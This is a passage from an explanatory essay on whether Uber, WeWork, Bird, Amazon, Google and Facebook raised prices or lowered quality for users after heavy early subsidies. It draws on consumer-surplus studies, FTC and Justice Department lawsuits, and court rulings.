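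Two companies can still keep prices higher than five would, without agreeing to do so. Wansley and Weinstein think investors may reasonably have hoped for this when they bought shares in Uber and Lyft. But we can't tell from the 92% rise whether those hopes came true. We would need to compare fares with the cost of supplying rides, including what drivers must earn to keep driving.

### How much riders gained

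Riders gained a lot from Uber while it was cheap. *Consumer surplus* is the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) estimated it for UberX from almost 50 million observations of individual riders in Chicago, Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco.

Their method relies on Uber's surge prices moving in steps. Two people can open the app under almost identical conditions and see different prices because one falls just below a step and the other just above it. Comparing the share of each group that books shows how much riders care about the price. Cohen and colleagues estimated that each dollar spent on UberX in 2015 gave riders about $1.60 of surplus on top. That came to $2.9 billion in the four cities and, by a rougher calculation, $6.8 billion across the country.

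UChicago News noted that two of the five researchers worked for Uber. That is a reason to look for a second estimate, but not to dismiss the first, because few outsiders could have obtained the data.

In *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy*, Lam and Liu (2017) estimated that riders gained 72 cents per dollar spent, less than half as much. They used prices and waiting times on Uber and Lyft in New York, and allowed for riders switching to taxis and public transport. The gains were largest at places and times where existing transport had been poor, so somebody who used to wait half an hour for a taxi in an outlying district would have gained more than somebody in midtown Manhattan.

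Investors paid for only a small part of the $6.8 billion. Uber's operating loss in 2015 was $1.3 billion worldwide. Even if all of it had gone to American UberX riders, it would explain less than a fifth of the total. The rest came from the service itself, including what it took from taxi firms, whose losses the estimate doesn't subtract.

It's harder to say how much of the gain riders kept after fares rose. On Cohen and colleagues' figures, a ride that cost $1 was worth $2.60 to the average rider. If the fare rose by 92%, to $1.92, riders would still gain at least 68 cents on average, but they could have lost more than half of their original gain. On Lam and Liu's figures, the same ride was worth only $1.72, so the average ride would no longer be worth taking, and only people who valued it more than most would still gain. Neither calculation allows for inflation or rising wages after the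 studies. Including them would make the results look better for riders.

There is also a problem with the comparison, because "without Uber" in 2015 meant a city that still had plenty of taxis. Where the taxis have since gone, riders can't get them back by deleting the app, so they may keep paying for rides that are a worse deal than the taxis were.

### WeWork and Bird

WeWork took long leases on offices, furnished them and rented out desks on short terms. It opened next to existing shared offices and undercut them. The owner of one rival, Blankspaces, told a reporter that he had to cut his monthly price per desk from $550 to $450 and then to $350. WeWork offered a client of another rival a year of free space in return for a two-year commitment.

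Office tenants benefited greatly from this, including those who never dealt with WeWork. A Blankspaces customer would have saved $2,400 a year. But the accounts WeWork filed in 2019 to go public showed losses of about $3 billion over three years. Investors concluded that WeWork was an ordinary property company with large losses, and it had to abandon the share sale.

Bird, an electric scooter rental company, was founded by Travis VanderZanden, a former executive at Lyft and Uber. The company covered pavements with scooters so that customers would always find one nearby, and it reached 120 cities within fourteen months. At first it charged as little as 10–15 cents a minute, plus $1 to unlock the scooter. In 2019, Bird shifted its focus from growth to covering its costs and raised the price per minute to 39 cents.

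That was a larger percentage increase than the 92% rise in Uber's and Lyft's fares, but Bird was still losing money in 2020. A company can more than double its price without having power over its customers if the old price was far enough below cost.

Wansley and Weinstein's figures show how differently their three examples of venture predation turned out:

| | Uber | WeWork | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
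| Highest private valuation | $76 billion | $47 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Value when it went public | $69.7 billion | $9.5 billion | $2.3 billion |
| What a founder took out early | $1.4 billion | $700 million | $44 million |

SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, put more than $20 billion into WeWork through investments and loans and lost most of it. Benchmark, an early investor, sold $315.5 million of its WeWork shares before the collapse. WeWork and Bird filed for bankruptcy in late 2023.

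Late investors therefore bore most of the losses, and much of their money paid for low prices for tenants and scooter riders. Rival businesses also suffered. The founder of NextSpace, another shared-office company, said venture capitalists had asked him why they should back him instead of WeWork. He gave up competing with WeWork in 2014, five years before outsiders could see from its accounts how much it was losing.

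### What did Uber have that they lacked?

Uber had a network effect within each city, whereas a new WeWork member in Indonesia did not benefit a member in Texas. Bird was in between, since a larger fleet made it more likely that a scooter would be nearby, but anyone could buy similar scooters from the same Chinese suppliers.

Lock-in can't be the whole explanation for Uber's survival, because switching was easy. Wansley and Weinstein point out that many riders and drivers had more than one app, and in 2023 thought Uber's network might unravel as the subsidies ended. The network hasn't unravelled, and Uber reported 202 million monthly users for the end of 2025, up 18% in a year.

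Uber's costs were also more flexible than WeWork's or Bird's, because drivers supplied the cars and absorbed much of the cost of slack periods. WeWork had committed to paying landlords rent for years ahead, even if its desks were empty. Bird had to replace stolen or broken scooters, and about a quarter of the revenue from each ride went on wear and these losses.

Uber and Bird also faced different rivals. Uber competed with taxi firms, which couldn't cut their fares, and with Lyft, which went public shortly before Uber and then had shareholders of its own who wanted the losses to stop. Bird competed with Lime, Scoot, Skip and Spin, as well as with scooters from Uber and Lyft. As long as any one of those companies had investors willing to pay for cheap rides, the others couldn't charge much more.

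Finally, Uber had enough cash to keep going. Even after its 2019 losses, it started 2020 with $11.3 billion. A company with the same business but less cash might have failed before 2023, and people would now remember it alongside WeWork.

### The companies nobody remembers

Few people remember Sidecar, although its founder came up with the idea of ride-hailing in private cars. Wansley and Weinstein point out that start-ups that fail early don't become household names, so the famous cases give a misleading idea of investors' odds. This mistake, called *survivorship bias*, also affects judgements about users.

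We can't tell from three well-known companies how often selling below cost lets a start-up overcharge its customers later, especially since Wansley and Weinstein picked them to illustrate a theory. If a hundred start-ups sold below cost and five ended up able to overcharge, the strategy would have worked one time in twenty. But people who remembered only ten of the hundred, including all five of those, would think it worked half the time. These numbers are invented, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

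The forgotten companies also pose a different danger to users from the one Uber's critics describe. A company that never gains power over its customers can't overcharge them, but it may not be able to keep serving them. A business that moved into a WeWork office for the free year had as much reason to worry about whether WeWork would survive as about the next year's rent.

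## Did Amazon stay cheap once shoppers and sellers depended on it?

Most people still think of Amazon as a cheap place to shop, more than thirty years after Jeff Bezos founded it. Critics therefore have a harder case to make against it than against Uber, whose fares visibly rose. Amazon went public in 1997 but didn't make a full-year profit until 2003, partly because it put growth ahead of short-term profit, according to a 2020 US House Judiciary Committee report on the biggest technology companies. In 2019 it earned over $11 billion on revenue of about $280 billion, but more than 60% of its operating income came from renting out computing power.

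So shoppers don't seem to be repaying Amazon's early losses through obviously high prices. But the independent businesses that sell through its site are also its customers. Critics mainly accuse Amazon of charging these sellers more and more, and say that shoppers unknowingly pay part of those charges.

### The price war over nappies

The best-known story about Amazon's low prices is about Quidsi, the company that ran Diapers.com. In early 2009 an internal Amazon document described Diapers.com as Amazon's "#1 short term competitor". Amazon offered to buy Quidsi that year, and the founders refused.

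Khan's account of what happened next, in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), relies heavily on a book by the journalist Brad Stone. Amazon cut its prices for nappies and other baby products by up to 30% and used software to track Diapers.com's prices and follow each change. In September 2010 it launched Amazon Mom, which gave parents a year of free two-day delivery (normally $79) and a further 30% off nappies if they took monthly deliveries. Quidsi's growth slowed, and its investors became wary of investing more. Its founders began talks with Walmart, and Amazon made a counteroffer of $540 million. Walmart's final bid was higher, but the founders chose Amazon, "largely out of fear" of what it would do to prices if they refused. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, reviewed the deal and allowed it.

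Amazon then made the offer less generous. It closed Amazon Mom to new members in November 2011. By February 2012 it had reduced the discount from 30% to 20% and free delivery from a year to three months. In 2014 it cut the discount on baby wipes to 5%.

Nobody has established how much Amazon lost on nappies. The House Judiciary Committee cites an Amazon document from April 2010 as evidence that the company was willing to lose over $200 million on them in one month. After Amazon Mom launched that autumn, executives at Quidsi, a rival, estimated the loss at $100 million over three months. GeekWire reported that when a congresswoman asked Bezos about the sum at a hearing, he said he didn't recall it.

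The episode is good evidence that Amazon would sell at a heavy loss to weaken a rival and then buy it. McGee argued that buying a rival is cheaper than ruining it, but his argument doesn't cover owners who don't want to sell, as Quidsi's founders didn't until the price war. The founders still did well from the sale, because the price was $200 million above Quidsi's last venture valuation (Primack, 2010, *Amazon to buy Diapers.com for $540 million*).

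It is much weaker evidence that parents ended up worse off. If a case of nappies costs $40 before any discount, reducing the discount from 30% to 20% raises the price from $28 to $32, which is still $8 below the full price. Amazon would have to sell 50 million cases at the extra $4 to recover $200 million. If a baby uses a case a month, that is a year's supply for about four million babies, roughly the number born in the United States each year.

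Khan argues that Amazon could recover the money it lost on nappies from other products or from suppliers, where courts applying the usual test for predatory pricing seldom look. In July 2010, two months before Amazon Mom began, the company wrote that its membership programmes aimed to build loyalty and encourage shopping across categories, not to make a profit in any single category. This is consistent with Khan's argument, but a supermarket with a loyalty card could write the same thing, so the document doesn't show that Amazon later overcharged anybody.

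Atkinson and Ward (2023), in *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform*, reject Khan's reading altogether. They describe the price war as ordinary competition, and argue that parents could always buy nappies in a shop and that new online retailers could easily enter the market. Khan disputes the last point, saying that no newcomer took Amazon on in baby products as it scaled back its discounts, and that the one start-up that tried to challenge Amazon, Jet.com, soon sold itself to Walmart. But the market shares she cites support her critics. Amazon had 43% of online sales of baby supplies, while Walmart had 23% and Target 18%, and both of those rivals have shops all over the country.

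Diapers.com itself may not have been able to keep its prices low. During the price war, an Amazon executive wrote that Quidsi expected to "lose lots of money" over the next few years. Amazon closed the business in 2017, saying it had tried for seven years to make it profitable, according to Reuters' *Amazon Is Cutting Hundreds of Jobs at This Unit* (2017). Some industry experts doubted that explanation. If it was true, Quidsi's investors had helped to pay for the prices that parents remembered fondly.

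Khan makes a similar argument about e-books. Amazon sold bestsellers below cost, and readers who bought e-books for a Kindle couldn't easily move them to another company's device. She concedes that nobody can tell whether Amazon later raised e-book prices, partly because it changes prices across its site more than 2.5 million times a day. She has firmer evidence about one supplier, the publisher Hachette. When Hachette renewed its contract, Amazon asked it to pay for services as basic as the pre-order button.

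### What sellers pay

Sellers depend on Amazon more than shoppers do. A survey cited by the House Judiciary Committee found that 37% of Amazon's independent sellers had no other source of income. Amazon generally forbids sellers to contact their customers, so a seller who leaves has to find new customers. Jeff Bezos told the committee that sellers had "a lot of options", but the Online Merchants Guild, which represents sellers, said that members who tried several sites often still made over 90% of their sales on Amazon.

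The FTC (2023) and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, while Khan chaired the agency. They alleged that Amazon had raised its fees so steeply that it reportedly took close to half of every dollar from the typical seller using its delivery service. One seller told the agency, "we have nowhere else to go and Amazon knows it."

Part of the half that Amazon takes covers storing, packing and delivering the goods, which a seller would otherwise have to pay somebody else to do, so it isn't all commission or profit. The dispute is over whether sellers freely choose Amazon's services. The FTC says they effectively have to buy delivery from Amazon to qualify for Prime, its paid membership with free fast delivery, and have to buy advertising for shoppers to find them. According to figures from the complaint reported in Publishers Weekly (2023), 70% of Amazon's shoppers never go past the first page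 of search results.

Amazon took in $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Faces Billions in Penalties From Potential FTC Ad Suit* (2026). That includes revenue from the sponsored listings at the top of its search results, which it sells by auction. In August 2026 the FTC and 22 states filed a separate suit accusing Amazon of rigging those auctions.

Amazon told advertisers that the winner of an ad auction would pay one cent more than the next highest bid. If one kettle maker bids $2 for a click and another bids $1.20, the first should pay $1.21. The FTC alleges that from 2019 Amazon secretly added what an Amazon document called an "invented auction participant", whose bid could push the price up towards the full $2. The FTC says winners paid their own full bid 30–40% of the time in 2021 and about 80% in 2024. Reuters' *Amazon sued by FTC, 22 US states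 over ad sales practices* (2026) puts the alleged cost to advertisers at $20 billion or more.

Amazon replies that advertisers bid according to results, whatever the auction's rules. It says that average winning bids fell by 50% between 2019 and 2025, and that the average cost of a click stayed flat after inflation. These figures suggest that many advertisers noticed they were paying closer to their full bids, so they bid less. If so, fewer of them were fooled than the FTC alleges, but Amazon may still not have told them the truth. Amazon also says the suit offers no evidence of harm to shoppers, while the FTC says advertisers largely passed the cost on to shoppers.

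### How a seller's fee can raise prices on other websites

Suppose a small company needs $18 from each kettle to cover its costs and make a normal profit. Selling and delivering through its own website takes 25% of the price, so it can charge $24 there. On Amazon, commission, delivery and advertising take 40%, so it has to charge $30. Now suppose Amazon's charges rise to 50%.

| Amazon's charges | Price on Amazon | Price on the company's website, if free to differ | Price on the company's website, if it must match Amazon |
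|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $30 | $24 | $30 |
| 50% | $36 | $24 | $36 |

If sellers can charge less on their own sites, shoppers have more reason to buy direct when Amazon raises its charges to sellers, so Amazon loses sales. The FTC alleges that Amazon removed this check by punishing sellers who charge less elsewhere. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) summarises a motion that the agency filed in October 2026. The FTC says that Amazon's contracts expressly banned such discounts until 2019, and that since 2015 Amazon has also removed sellers from the "Buy Box" when it finds a lower price on another site. The Buy Box is the part of the page with the "Add to Cart" button, and industry experts estimate that about 80% of Amazon's sales go through it.

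A company that makes most of its sales on Amazon can't risk that, so it raises the price on its own website to $36. A shopper there pays $12 more than necessary, even though Amazon never handles the kettle. A new marketplace with lower fees would also struggle, because sellers would be afraid to offer lower prices on it.

Amazon says its pricing rules protect customers' trust. The claim has some merit, since a shopper who pays $36 for a kettle on Amazon and then sees it for $24 on another site will feel cheated, and Amazon would prefer the seller to charge $24 on both. But if Amazon takes half the price, a $24 sale there leaves the seller with only $12, and the seller needs $18. The higher Amazon's fees are, the more likely its rule is to raise prices on other sites rather than lower them on Amazon.

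My kettle company passes the whole fee on to shoppers, but a real one with many competitors might have to absorb some of it, which would hurt the seller instead of the shopper. The FTC and the states estimate the overall cost to American consumers at more than $11 billion a year, or roughly $80 per household, but no court has tested that estimate yet.

### Project Nessie

Some of the alleged price rises were in Amazon's own prices, not those of independent sellers. According to WRAL TechWire's account of the complaint, Amazon noticed in the early 2010s that other retailers reliably copied its prices on certain products. The FTC says Amazon then built an algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, to find those products. Amazon would raise the price of a toaster, say, from $20 to $22, and once its competitors had followed, shoppers couldn't buy it for less elsewhere. The FTC alleges that Amazon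 made more than $1 billion in extra profit this way. The Daily Upside dates the program to 2015–2019.

Amazon agrees that Nessie existed but says it was meant to stop the company's price-matching from driving prices "so low that they were unsustainable". It told Courthouse News that the project ran for a few years on some products, didn't work as intended and ended years ago. The two accounts overlap, because a program that stops prices from falling also makes shoppers pay more than they otherwise would. They differ over whether a sensible retailer could have sustained the lower prices that Nessie prevented. A billion dollars over several years is small for a company that took in $280 billion in 2019 alone.

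Nessie would have worked even on shoppers who weren't locked in, because comparing prices protects them only if some retailer is willing to charge less. The FTC alleges that Amazon also discouraged rivals from charging less, by matching their discounts so quickly that they lost margin without gaining customers. Shoppers get a lower price that day but fewer discounts later. According to a less redacted version of the complaint, quoted by GeekWire, Amazon itself predicted that "prices will go up".

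### What the courts have decided

No court has ruled on whether Amazon's fees, its penalties for sellers or Project Nessie broke the law. In 2024 Judge John Chun let the FTC's main case go ahead but dismissed some of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). Both sides filed their answers to each other's main pretrial requests on 25 November 2026, and Chun is due to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes an argument over whether to postpone the trial, because California has its own price-fixing case against Amazon and the judge there has called a January start unrealistic.

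Some of the facts are better established than the legal claims. Amazon certainly had a rule against sellers charging less elsewhere, because British regulators closed an investigation in 2013 after it agreed to drop the rule there. If the FTC's dates are right, American sellers were subject to such a rule for about six more years. The lawsuit doesn't seem to have made Amazon more generous. *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026) reports that three years after the lawsuit began, sellers were saying that fees and policies had become even worse.

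In the case that most directly concerned shoppers, the FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without their clear consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle ($1 billion as a penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds), without admitting wrongdoing. WNYC's *The U.S. sues Amazon again* calls the settlement historic.

A settlement doesn't prove wrongdoing, but an awkward cancellation process makes it harder for members to leave. Prime members also spend more than other customers, averaging $1,400 a year on Amazon against $600 in one survey. Some of that gap may reflect lock-in, as critics argue, because people who have paid for free delivery want to use it. But people who already shop a lot on Amazon also have the most reason to join.

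### Have shoppers gained anyway?

Shoppers have almost certainly gained more from online shopping than the FTC says Amazon has cost them. *Assessing the Gains from E-Commerce* (Dolfen, Einav and colleagues, 2023) used Visa card records to estimate that online shopping was worth over $1,000 a year per American household by 2017. Higher-income households and people in densely populated counties gained more.

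That estimate covers all online shops, not just Amazon, and compares online shopping with having none. The FTC's $80 figure measures Amazon's prices against what they would be under fairer rules. Both could be right, in which case shoppers are far better off than before online shopping but still pay more than they should.

Shoppers may benefit more from Amazon's wide selection than from its low prices. In *Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy* (2003), Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith estimated that readers gained seven to ten times as much from the wider choice of books online as from lower prices. Most of the choice on Amazon comes from independent sellers, who offered more than 80% of the distinct items on its American site in 2020. If high fees drove many of them out of business, shoppers would lose some of that choice, and a comparison of prices wouldn't show the loss.

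The price-tracking company Profitero found in 2024 that Amazon was on average 14% cheaper than other large American online retailers. This is evidence against the claim that Amazon overcharges its customers, but it is weaker than it seems. If Amazon's penalties push up prices on other websites, as the FTC alleges, Amazon can look cheap beside them even if its own prices are high. Settling the matter would require estimating what prices would be without the penalties, and the two sides' experts are likely to disagree about that in court.

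The evidence is better on whether Amazon favours its own brands in search results. An Amazon lawyer told Congress in 2019 that the company's algorithms predict what customers want to buy regardless of who sells it. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, tested this by having volunteers install a browser extension that recorded their searches. Amazon's own brands ranked higher than similar products from other companies. The researchers could compare products only on what they could observe, such as prices and ratings, so Amazon's might have been better in some way they missed.

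The FTC also alleges that Amazon hid independent experts' reviews and promoted its own products as "expert recommendations" (Modern Retail, 2023). But Amazon told the House Judiciary Committee that it had only about 158,000 products under its own brands, while Prime members could choose from over 100 million items. In the browser study, being an Amazon brand raised a product's position by only 30–60% as much as paying for a sponsored listing did. Sponsored listings are therefore a bigger problem than Amazon's own brands for shoppers who want the best value.

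## What happened to quality and privacy where the service was free?

Shoppers who suspect Amazon of overcharging can compare its prices with another shop's. Google and Facebook charge their users nothing, but users give up quality and privacy instead, and the service can get worse for them while remaining free. A search engine can show four advertisements above the first result instead of one, and a social network can record which other websites its members visit. Either can also spend less on improving the product.

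The *quality-adjusted price* of a service is what users give up, in money, attention or data, relative to the quality they receive. Suppose somebody could put monthly dollar figures on all of this for one user of a free app:

| | Value of the app | Cost of ads and data collection | Cost per dollar of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years ago | $30 | $6 | 20 cents |
| Today | $50 | $8 | 16 cents |
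| Today, with stronger competition | $50 | $5 | 10 cents |

In this invented example, the burden of ads and data collection on the user has grown by a third in ten years, but the app has improved so much that its quality-adjusted price has fallen. The user is better off than before, which a critic who counted only the ads would miss. The user could still have reason to complain, because stronger competition would lower the quality-adjusted price by another $3 a month.

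Real figures are hard to find. People disagree about how much an ad bothers them, and few know what a company has recorded about them. Nobody can measure the last row, because it describes a market that doesn't exist.

### The founders' warning

As doctoral students at Stanford, Google's founders predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers" (Brin and Page, 1998, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*). Their prototype returned a study of how phones distract drivers when someone searched for "cellular phone". An engine that sold ads to phone companies, they wrote, would have difficulty justifying that result to them.

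They had also noticed that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's homepage when someone typed in the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad linked to that search, and a better engine would have made the ad unnecessary.

Brin and Page thought that users would rarely catch this sort of bias, because even experts find search engines hard to evaluate. They wanted a competitive search engine "that is transparent and in the academic realm". Google became a company that same year and started selling ads in 2000. (The same conflict of interest arises for any free service that takes up advertising, as ChatGPT has.)

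### How Google held its position

Much of what outsiders know about Google's later conduct comes from a lawsuit that the US Justice Department and nearly every state brought in 2020. In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2024), Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that "Google is a monopolist, and it has acted as one to maintain its monopoly."

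Google handled 80% of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020, when its share on mobile devices was almost 95%. Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had about 6%. Many people never change the search engine that comes with their phone or browser, and Google pays to be that engine. In 2021 it paid phone makers, browser developers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion, nearly four times all its other search costs combined. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Only about 5% of searches on iPhones go to a general search engine other than Google.

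Mehta objected to the contracts mainly because they were exclusive. Google's partners agreed not to preload any rival, so rivals received fewer searches. Search companies use data on what people click to improve their results, which is harder with fewer searches.

Users hadn't necessarily ended up with a bad product, though. Mehta called Google "the industry's highest quality search engine", but noted that Bing was about as good on desktop computers.

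### Would worse results have cost Google money?

In 2020 Google tested the effect of making its search results worse by weakening some of its ranking systems for about three months. By Google's measure, this reduced quality twice as much as removing Wikipedia would. Search revenue fell by only 0.66–0.99%.

Mehta concluded that Google could make its search much worse and lose little revenue, and he treated this as a sign of monopoly power. A Google executive, Pandu Nayak, testified that larger cuts in quality might drive people away much faster. Three months is also a short time for people to notice that their searches are going badly and try something else.

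The percentages are small, but on Google's 2021 advertising revenue of $146 billion they come to roughly $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year. Google would presumably want something in return for losing that much, such as lower costs or more clicks on ads.

The experiment concerns what Google could have got away with, but at least one episode suggests that it still cared about keeping up with rivals. In 2017 Google found that Bing delivered its first result sooner than Google did 98% of the time, by about 300 milliseconds. It responded with a programme, code-named Project Folly, that made its own search faster.

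The plaintiffs had less success with privacy. Google decided to keep 18 months of a user's search history by default, although 74% of people in one survey wanted less than a year and 49% wanted a month or less. Google said it needed more than a year to capture seasonal patterns. But an executive testified that 13 months "felt like a really weird number" and 18 felt better.

Mehta called the choice of 18 months largely arbitrary, but he didn't accept Google's privacy record as proof of monopoly power. Search history can improve results, so users may be willing to give up some privacy for better search. The plaintiffs also had no framework for judging whether Google's protections were worse than they should have been. They could point to some harm from data collection but couldn't weigh it against the benefit to users.

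### Raising advertisers' prices

The evidence about advertisers is much clearer, because they pay in dollars and Google kept records of its experiments on them.

Google sells search ads by auction. It scores each ad, roughly, by multiplying the bid by the chance that someone will click. If a hotel bids $5 a click and its ad has a 20% chance of a click, it scores 1. A rival that bids $4 and has a 10% chance scores 0.4. The hotel wins and pays just enough to beat the rival's score, which is about $2 a click.

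Now suppose Google treats the rival's chance as 15%. The rival's score rises to 0.6, and the hotel pays about $3. Neither hotel has changed its bid, and the same ad appears in the same place.

Google called this "squashing" and said it gave smaller advertisers a better chance. Mehta wasn't persuaded, since Google showed the same ads on about 95% of searches afterwards. Google later introduced a method that sometimes swapped the top two ads at random, so an advertiser who wanted to be sure of first place had to outbid the runner-up by a wide margin.

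Google often raised ad prices by 5–15% at a time and found that about half of the extra revenue lasted after advertisers had adjusted their bids. One internal document described a 10% increase as "safe" because it was "within usual WoW noise", meaning that prices moved by that much from week to week anyway. Google planned to roll out one especially large change over 18 months. Its research found that advertisers mostly blamed higher prices on themselves, their competitors or the time of year.

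Google made these changes without considering what Bing charged. Its revenue from Google.com grew steadily, by about 20% a year, from 2010 to 2018. Krugman expects companies with locked-in customers to raise prices gradually and stealthily, and few have left as detailed a record of doing so as Google.

Advertisers also lost some control over what they were buying. Google cut back its reports on which searches had triggered an ad, and the share of keywords hidden from JPMorgan Chase rose from about 5% to 20%. In 2014 Google stopped letting advertisers opt out of having their ads matched to misspelled searches, although advertisers responsible for about a quarter of its ad revenue had done so.

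Google argued in its defence that its ads had improved by more than their price had risen. People clicked on about 10% of the ads in 2011 and over 30% in 2021. This argument is weaker than it sounds because advertisers pay for each click. Suppose a click costs $1 and one click in 50 leads to a sale, so each sale costs $50. If the price rises to $1.50 a click, each sale costs $75, however many people click. The cost per sale stays at $50 only if a larger share of clicks leads to sales.

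Mehta thought more clicks might well mean better results for advertisers, but he found the evidence weak because the growth of mobile search and online shopping could also explain the increase. He added that better ads wouldn't have excused the pricing. If an ad is worth $10 to an advertiser, Google could adjust its auction until the price approached $9. In a competitive market, a rival could offer the same ad for $7.

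Mehta therefore had good evidence that Google had exploited the businesses that pay it. He had much less evidence that people using the free search engine were worse off, though they may have been if advertisers passed their costs on to customers.

### What the court ordered

A year later, the remedies ruling in *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025) banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, its Chrome browser and its AI assistants. Google also has to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and disclose material changes to its ad auctions, so that it can't raise prices "by secretly fine-tuning" the auctions.

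But he refused to make Google sell Chrome. He also let it keep paying for default placement, because a ban would have hurt the companies that receive the money, in some cases severely. Users won't have to see a screen asking them to choose a search engine. Advertisers didn't get back their old reports or control over keywords.

One reason for this restraint was the arrival of chatbots. Mehta wrote that the emergence of generative AI "changed the course of this case". No witness at the 2023 trial had described it as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing talked mostly about it. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots.

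Drastic measures seemed less necessary to Mehta because many well-funded AI companies might challenge Google in a way no search engine had. He admitted that none had yet taken any of Google's share of the search market. AI may even have strengthened Google, because searches rose by 1.5–2% after it began putting AI-written summaries above its results.

His other reason was that the remedy should depend on how much of Google's dominance the contracts explained. They had contributed significantly, but so had good engineering and Microsoft's slowness in adapting to smartphones.

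The main criticism of the original ruling is Google's argument that it won by being better, that it already had 80% of searches before the disputed contracts, and that no browser or phone maker wanted a different default. If this is right, the contracts did users little harm, because most would have chosen Google anyway. But then it's hard to see why Google paid $26.3 billion in a single year for a position it would have won on quality alone. Mehta was also concerned about rivals that might have improved with more searches, and nobody can say how good they would have become.

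Both sides have appealed. Google argues that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government wants the appeals court to uphold the verdict but stop Google from sharing its ad revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that without a ban on payments, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google have jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

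### Facebook's promises about privacy

Facebook at first used privacy to set itself apart from rivals such as MySpace. Its early policy promised not to use cookies to collect private information about users, as the legal scholar Dina Srinivasan recounts in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019). In 2014 the company began targeting ads based on the other websites people visited. Srinivasan argues that it could do this only because its serious rivals had gone by then.

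After an outcry over new terms of service in 2009, Facebook also promised its users a vote on future changes, which would be binding if 30% of them took part. In 2012 it proposed to abolish the votes. About 88% of voters opposed this, but only some 670,000 of its billion users voted, so Facebook went ahead.

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking several privacy promises. In 2009, for example, Facebook had made friend lists public even for people who had chosen to hide them. Facebook settled without paying a fine and accepted an order not to mislead users about privacy again. In 2018, journalists revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used the quiz app that collected it. The FTC decided that Facebook had violated the earlier order and imposed a $5 billion penalty.

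The penalty was a record for a privacy case, but less than a month of Facebook's revenue. A court approved the settlement in 2020, and the parties are still arguing over who enforces it. A lawyer for the company, now called Meta, has told a judge that only his court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

### The WhatsApp promises

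When Facebook bought the messaging app WhatsApp in 2014, WhatsApp charged about a dollar a year and carried no advertising. Jan Koum, one of its founders, told users that "nothing" would change for them and that they could still count on having no ads interrupt their conversations. The FTC wrote to both companies to remind them that WhatsApp's existing privacy promises still applied.

In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and other account data with Facebook, partly to improve the ads people saw there. Existing users had 30 days to refuse that use of their data. Koum may well have meant what he said in 2014, but after the sale Facebook could overrule him.

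The European Commission asked about this before it approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, and Facebook replied that it couldn't reliably match people's accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission later found that Facebook staff had known in 2014 that such matching was possible. In 2017 it fined the company €110 million for giving misleading information, but left the purchase in place. The fine was under 1% of the $19 billion that Facebook had offered for WhatsApp, so a company in the same position might reasonably regard it as a cost of doing business. Ireland's privacy regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021 for not explaining clearly what it did with people's data.

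WhatsApp also got better in some ways. In 2016 it dropped its annual fee and encrypted all messages so that not even Facebook could read them. When it introduced ads in 2025, it put them in a separate tab and not in people's chats, so it has kept its promise about interruptions, if the promise is taken literally.

WhatsApp's quality-adjusted price went up for users who dislike Facebook having their phone number, but down for those who care more about the dollar they saved and the encryption they gained.

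### Did Facebook and Instagram get worse?

The FTC sued Facebook in 2020, arguing that the company had protected a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp, purchases the agency had allowed. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025).

The FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the ruling. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains that the law the agency relied on covers only present or imminent violations. That requirement made the case harder to win because TikTok had become a major competitor since 2018.

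The FTC argued in part that Meta had raised the quality-adjusted price of its apps, citing more ads, unhappier users and fewer posts from friends.

Meta showed its users more ads. Boasberg accepted that users dislike ads, which Mark Zuckerberg had described to Meta's board as a "tax", but he found the dislike slight. Facebook users who saw no ads spent only 7% more time on it. In Europe, where regulators made Meta offer versions without ads for €5.99 or €7.99 a month, fewer than one user in 10,000 subscribed. He also found that the ads had improved, since people increasingly bought things through them.

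The European figure shows that hardly anyone thinks avoiding the ads is worth €6 a month. The ads could still annoy most users enough that avoiding them would be worth €2 or €3.

In Meta's surveys, people had become less likely to say that Facebook cared about its users or was good for the world. Judge Boasberg thought the answers mostly reflected news coverage. Scores rose when Zuckerberg pledged much of his wealth to charity, and they varied between countries where the app was identical. The biggest drop in scores in the company's history followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which Boasberg agreed had exposed real privacy problems. The FTC argued that unhappy users who stay must have nowhere else to go. Boasberg replied that they had been turning to other apps "in droves".

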